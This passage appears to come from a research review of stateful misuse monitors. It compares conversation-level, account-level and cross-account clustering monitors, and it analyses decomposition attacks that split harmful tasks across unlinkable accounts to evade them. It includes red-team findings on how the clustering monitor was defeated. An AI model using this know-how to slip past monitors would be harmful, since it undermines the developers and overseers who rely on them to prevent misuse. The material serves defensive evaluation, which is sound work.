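| What the monitor judges | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | Flagged at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All the requests so far, taken together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
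| The agent's current action, in the light of the whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that one model picks out and another scores | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

A monitor that reads the whole conversation flags about 95% of harmful conversations, compared with 78% for a monitor that reads one message at a time. The single-message monitor still does fairly well, perhaps because an agent's message often describes what the agent is about to do.

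The timing scores are much lower. A flag counts as timely only if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful and no later than the action that completes the goal. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, and counting flags up to four messages early as timely raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. When Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags, many were on preparatory steps, and only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation. The low scores are therefore less worrying than they look, at least for a developer who would rather stop a dangerous project during its preparation.

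Most of the models used as monitors also flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations even when the agent refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. But a refused request may be one of the more useful pieces of evidence for a monitor that looks at a whole account.

Good results on split tasks may not carry over to other kinds of misuse. The monitor that judged all the requests together had an AUC of only 0.52 on prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. Judging the agent's actions instead raised that AUC to 0.985 and lowered the AUC on split tasks by less than 0.01.

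A single Gemma model wrote the agents' side of every conversation, and other language models labelled where the harm began. Pramod and colleagues also caution that a good score doesn't show how a monitor would perform against someone deliberately trying to avoid it.

### One account

A person who asks about yeast on Monday and oven temperatures on Thursday will probably use two conversations, so a monitor can connect the questions only if it has the account's history. Brown and colleagues tested this kind of monitor on their benchmark, which also measures misuse uplift.

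The first tests used single requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, had to distinguish pieces of the benchmark's dangerous questions from pieces of WMDP questions, which models answer freely. Its AUC was 0.60 on this task and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the test material raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89, so the pieces were still harder to recognise than jailbreaks even after training on very similar examples.

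The account monitor first uses a trained classifier to score every request in a user's history and keep up to 30 of the most suspicious. A language model then reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. In the tests, each history contained between 10 and 400 requests. Keeping the most suspicious requests works better than keeping the most recent ones, because the most recent ones can leave out an older suspicious request that was followed by many ordinary questions.

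With the larger model, Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 when it judged requests separately to 0.86 when it judged each user's requests together. An AUC of 0.86 means that, given one harmful and one harmless user, the model would rank them correctly 86% of the time on average. The trained version of Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The history seems to help mainly when the model is capable enough to connect 30 requests, so newer models might gain more.

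An AUC of 0.86 may still mean far too many false alarms for a public service. Suppose the monitor catches 60% of harmful users when it flags 10% of harmless ones, which is plausible for that AUC. In a service with 100,000 users, ten of them harmful, it would catch six and flag 9,999 harmless people. About one flagged user in 1,700 would be harmful. That might be tolerable if a flag only led to another automatic check, but not if it closed the account. Brown and colleagues also found that false alarms rise when harmful requests make up a small share of what a person asks.

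The monitor depends on the developer being able to trace all of a person's requests to one account. Brown and colleagues argue that it is still useful, because opening accounts takes effort and Anthropic banned accounts as part of its response to the espionage campaign.

### Many accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested a monitor that compares requests from different accounts. Their test attacks divided computer-security exercises among agents in separate accounts. An open-weight model that could solve none of the exercises alone solved 37 to 40% of them by directing GPT-5.2 agents that were each given only part of an exercise.

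The monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor scores the request for suspicion, using only the conversation it belongs to.
2. The system turns the conversation into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. It adds the conversation to the cluster of earlier conversations with the closest numbers, or starts a new cluster if none is close.
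4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the request.

Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. Only a small share of requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

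The researchers hid the attacks among ordinary coding and web conversations. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
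| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the higher traffic level, clustering halved the number of false alarms when the monitor was set to catch 85% of attacks, but the resulting false-alarm rate of 4.30% is still high. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, the monitor would refuse about 1,170 of the harmless ones. Harmful conversations are probably far less than one in a hundred on a real service, and Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows.

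They also report that the clustering monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. At the higher traffic level, their measure of delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. But the measure counts a missed attack at its full length, and the clustering monitor caught 85.0% of attacks in this comparison while the standard monitor caught 68.3%, so part of the fall comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner. If the monitor catches an attack after 20 steps, the attacker also already has some of the answers.

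Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They found that related requests could end up in neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The final version checks several clusters at once and removes duplicates. The monitor was also good at catching ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts. But Brown, Bhargav and colleagues conclude that it does not solve distributed misuse, because it works only when the pieces of a task are similar enough to be grouped together.

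Liao and colleagues describe a related system that searches a large store of earlier requests for ones that seem to share an aim with the new request, then classifies them together. They train the search to match requests by intention because pieces of one task may share little wording. They present the system as one part of a safeguard rather than a complete one.

### Who combines the answers

Better clustering can't solve every case, because a service sees the requests but not what happens to the answers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) work out how much this limitation matters.

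Suppose that one account asks the payroll system for the average salary in Ana's office, and another asks for the average among everyone who joined before this year. Someone who holds both accounts can calculate Ana's salary, but two managers who hold one account each and never compare figures can't. The system's records are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only those records has to treat them alike. A more capable monitor would have the same problem, even if it also read the answers, because the answers would be the same too.

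The service can still protect the salary by refusing one of the averages to everybody, at the expense of people who want it for ordinary reasons. Sun and colleagues prove how large this expense must be under certain conditions. The attacker gets one attempt at each part of the task and has no other way to complete it. Legitimate users ask for the same parts, and nothing in the service's records distinguishes their requests from the attacker's. Each request also belongs to only one task. The lowest attack success rate that any monitor can then guarantee is

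max(0, 1 − B/D)

Here B is the expected number of matching legitimate requests that the service blocks, and D is the number it would have to block for full protection. Blocking any one necessary part stops a task, so the least disruptive choice is to block the part that the fewest legitimate users want. D is the total number of legitimate requests for those parts across all the tasks the service wants to protect against.

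In the payroll example, suppose that four other people ask for the office average and nine ask for the average of the earlier joiners. Blocking the office average stops fewer legitimate requests, so D = 4. If the service is willing to block one legitimate request on average, B = 1 and the attacker succeeds 1 − 1/4 = 75% of the time. The service can achieve this by refusing all five requests for the office average on a randomly chosen quarter of occasions. A cleverer rule can't do better, because the attacker's request looks the same as the other four, so blocking it more often would also block more legitimate requests.

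The formula also shows why an attacker's partial knowledge makes defence harder on legitimate users. If the office's total wage bill is in a published budget, the attacker no longer needs the office average. The service then has to block the other average, which nine legitimate users want, so D rises to 9. With B still at 1, the attacker succeeds about 89% of the time. If the attacker needs something that no legitimate user asks for, the service can block it without affecting legitimate users.

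### When legitimate users are recognisable

Sun and colleagues tested their theory on 91 synthetic programming tasks made up of 365 pieces of functionality, along with 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. Language models wrote the legitimate requests. The test did not cover biology.

If every legitimate user appeared only once under an unfamiliar identity, full protection would require blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 legitimate requests, or 17.54%. If a service blocked only 1% of them, about 114, the attacker would succeed about 94% of the time under the formula.

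Full protection required refusing only 0.80% of legitimate requests when the service could recognise legitimate users by repetition. In this version, the legitimate requests for each piece came from a stable group that the service saw repeatedly, while the attacker's request came from somewhere new. The service could refuse the first request from an unfamiliar group and allow later requests from groups it knew. One refusal for each of the 91 tasks accounts for the 0.80%.

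Real services presumably lie between these extremes. The researchers also tried 800 random ways of grouping the legitimate requests, again capping blocked requests at 1%. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results fell between 36% and 91%. A developer therefore can't predict how well such a monitor will work without knowing how its legitimate users behave.

All these figures allow one attempt at each part, and repeated attempts weaken the protection.

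Sun and colleagues then tested eight practical monitors, with limits of 1% on blocked matching requests and 0.5% on blocked unrelated ones. On the main test set, the best monitor within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. An adapted version of the clustering monitor blocked nothing. These results don't contradict Brown, Bhargav and colleagues', because the two studies tested different things. In the clustering study, any computer-security exercise counted as misuse and most of the harmless traffic was presumably about something else, so a monitor could often detect misuse by recognising the subject. That was not enough in Sun and colleagues' study, where legitimate users wanted exactly what the attacker wanted.

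The practical monitors that used a language model as a judge were also limited by its size of only two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. A better judge would probably recognise more of the pieces. But even a monitor with an exact list of which request supplied which piece had to block 22.3% of matching legitimate requests to stop every attack in Sun and colleagues' main test. A monitor that also knew who would combine the answers would stop every attack without blocking anyone else. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from not knowing who receives the answers, rather than from failing to understand the requests.

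### Identity and access

Sun and colleagues name remedies that either give the service more information or restrict what people can combine. The most direct is reliable identity linkage, which means knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Brown and colleagues suggest that developers could check identities or payment details, as banks must under know-your-customer rules. The developer would then hold a record of who asked about what, and people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous would lose access.

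Privacy-preserving credentials could make identity checks less intrusive. In principle, they let someone prove a fact, such as having only one account, without revealing their name. Some organisation would still have to issue them and decide who qualifies. Even perfect identity checks don't reveal whether two verified people share their answers, or whether one person is also asking another company's model.

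A service could also rely on an account's reputation, charge for access or limit how many requests each person can make. A limit per verified person would make Glukhov and colleagues' leakage cap more practical, because the developer would know how many answers to plan for. But a limit could hinder researchers, who often send many requests, and a price high enough to discourage a well-funded group would shut out most students.

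Scoped authorisation gives people access only to the subjects or tools they need for a stated purpose. A hospital laboratory might get detailed answers about the organisms it works with, while other users get general ones. Anthropic chose a broad version of this when it decided to offer Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Someone has to vet the applicants, and the process favours established institutions over small laboratories, independent researchers and people in countries that the developer doesn't serve.

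Developers can also restrict what leaves their systems, for example by letting an agent run an analysis in a closed environment and return only the result. This limits what a user can combine elsewhere, but it makes the tool less useful to users who need to check or build on the intermediate work.

These measures would move a service towards the lower false-block rates in Sun and colleagues' results, since a registered laboratory that returns every week is easy to recognise. But a rule that trusts familiar users puts nearly all of the remaining false blocks on newcomers, so an average of 0.80% could hide a much higher rate for first requests.

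### What an evaluation should report

Sun and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims success for a stateful monitor should report:

- the unit over which the monitor adds up evidence, such as a conversation, an account or a cluster
- the evidence that the requests in one unit belong together, and why the unit should match the people who share answers
- what happens after the monitor blocks a request
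- whether new identities, repeated attempts or feedback from the monitor change the results, and what new identities or further attempts would cost an attacker

They also say that the test should include legitimate users who want the same capabilities as the attacker. Without them, a monitor can lower the attack success rate just by refusing everyone who asks about a subject. The table compares the studies on these points.

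| Study | Unit | What links the requests | Legitimate requests in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | The conversation record | Similar but harmless tasks |
| Brown and colleagues | One account | An account assumed to be stable | Pieces of related questions that models answer |
| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Clusters across accounts | Similarity of content | Ordinary coding and web conversations |
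| Sun and colleagues | Several, from single requests to all traffic | Varies by monitor | Requests for exactly the same functionality |

The AUC of 0.86 for accounts and the 85% of attacks caught by clustering can't be compared directly, because the two results use different units, different legitimate traffic and different definitions of success.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several turns, recommends that evaluations also measure how early a monitor intervenes and whether its decision stays stable as the conversation continues. It says that researchers still particularly need standard datasets of tasks split across sessions. Outside researchers would struggle to build a realistic one because public collections of chatbot conversations don't show which accounts belong together or who shares answers. A developer could at least estimate D for its own service by counting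 how many of its users ask for each part of a sensitive biology task.
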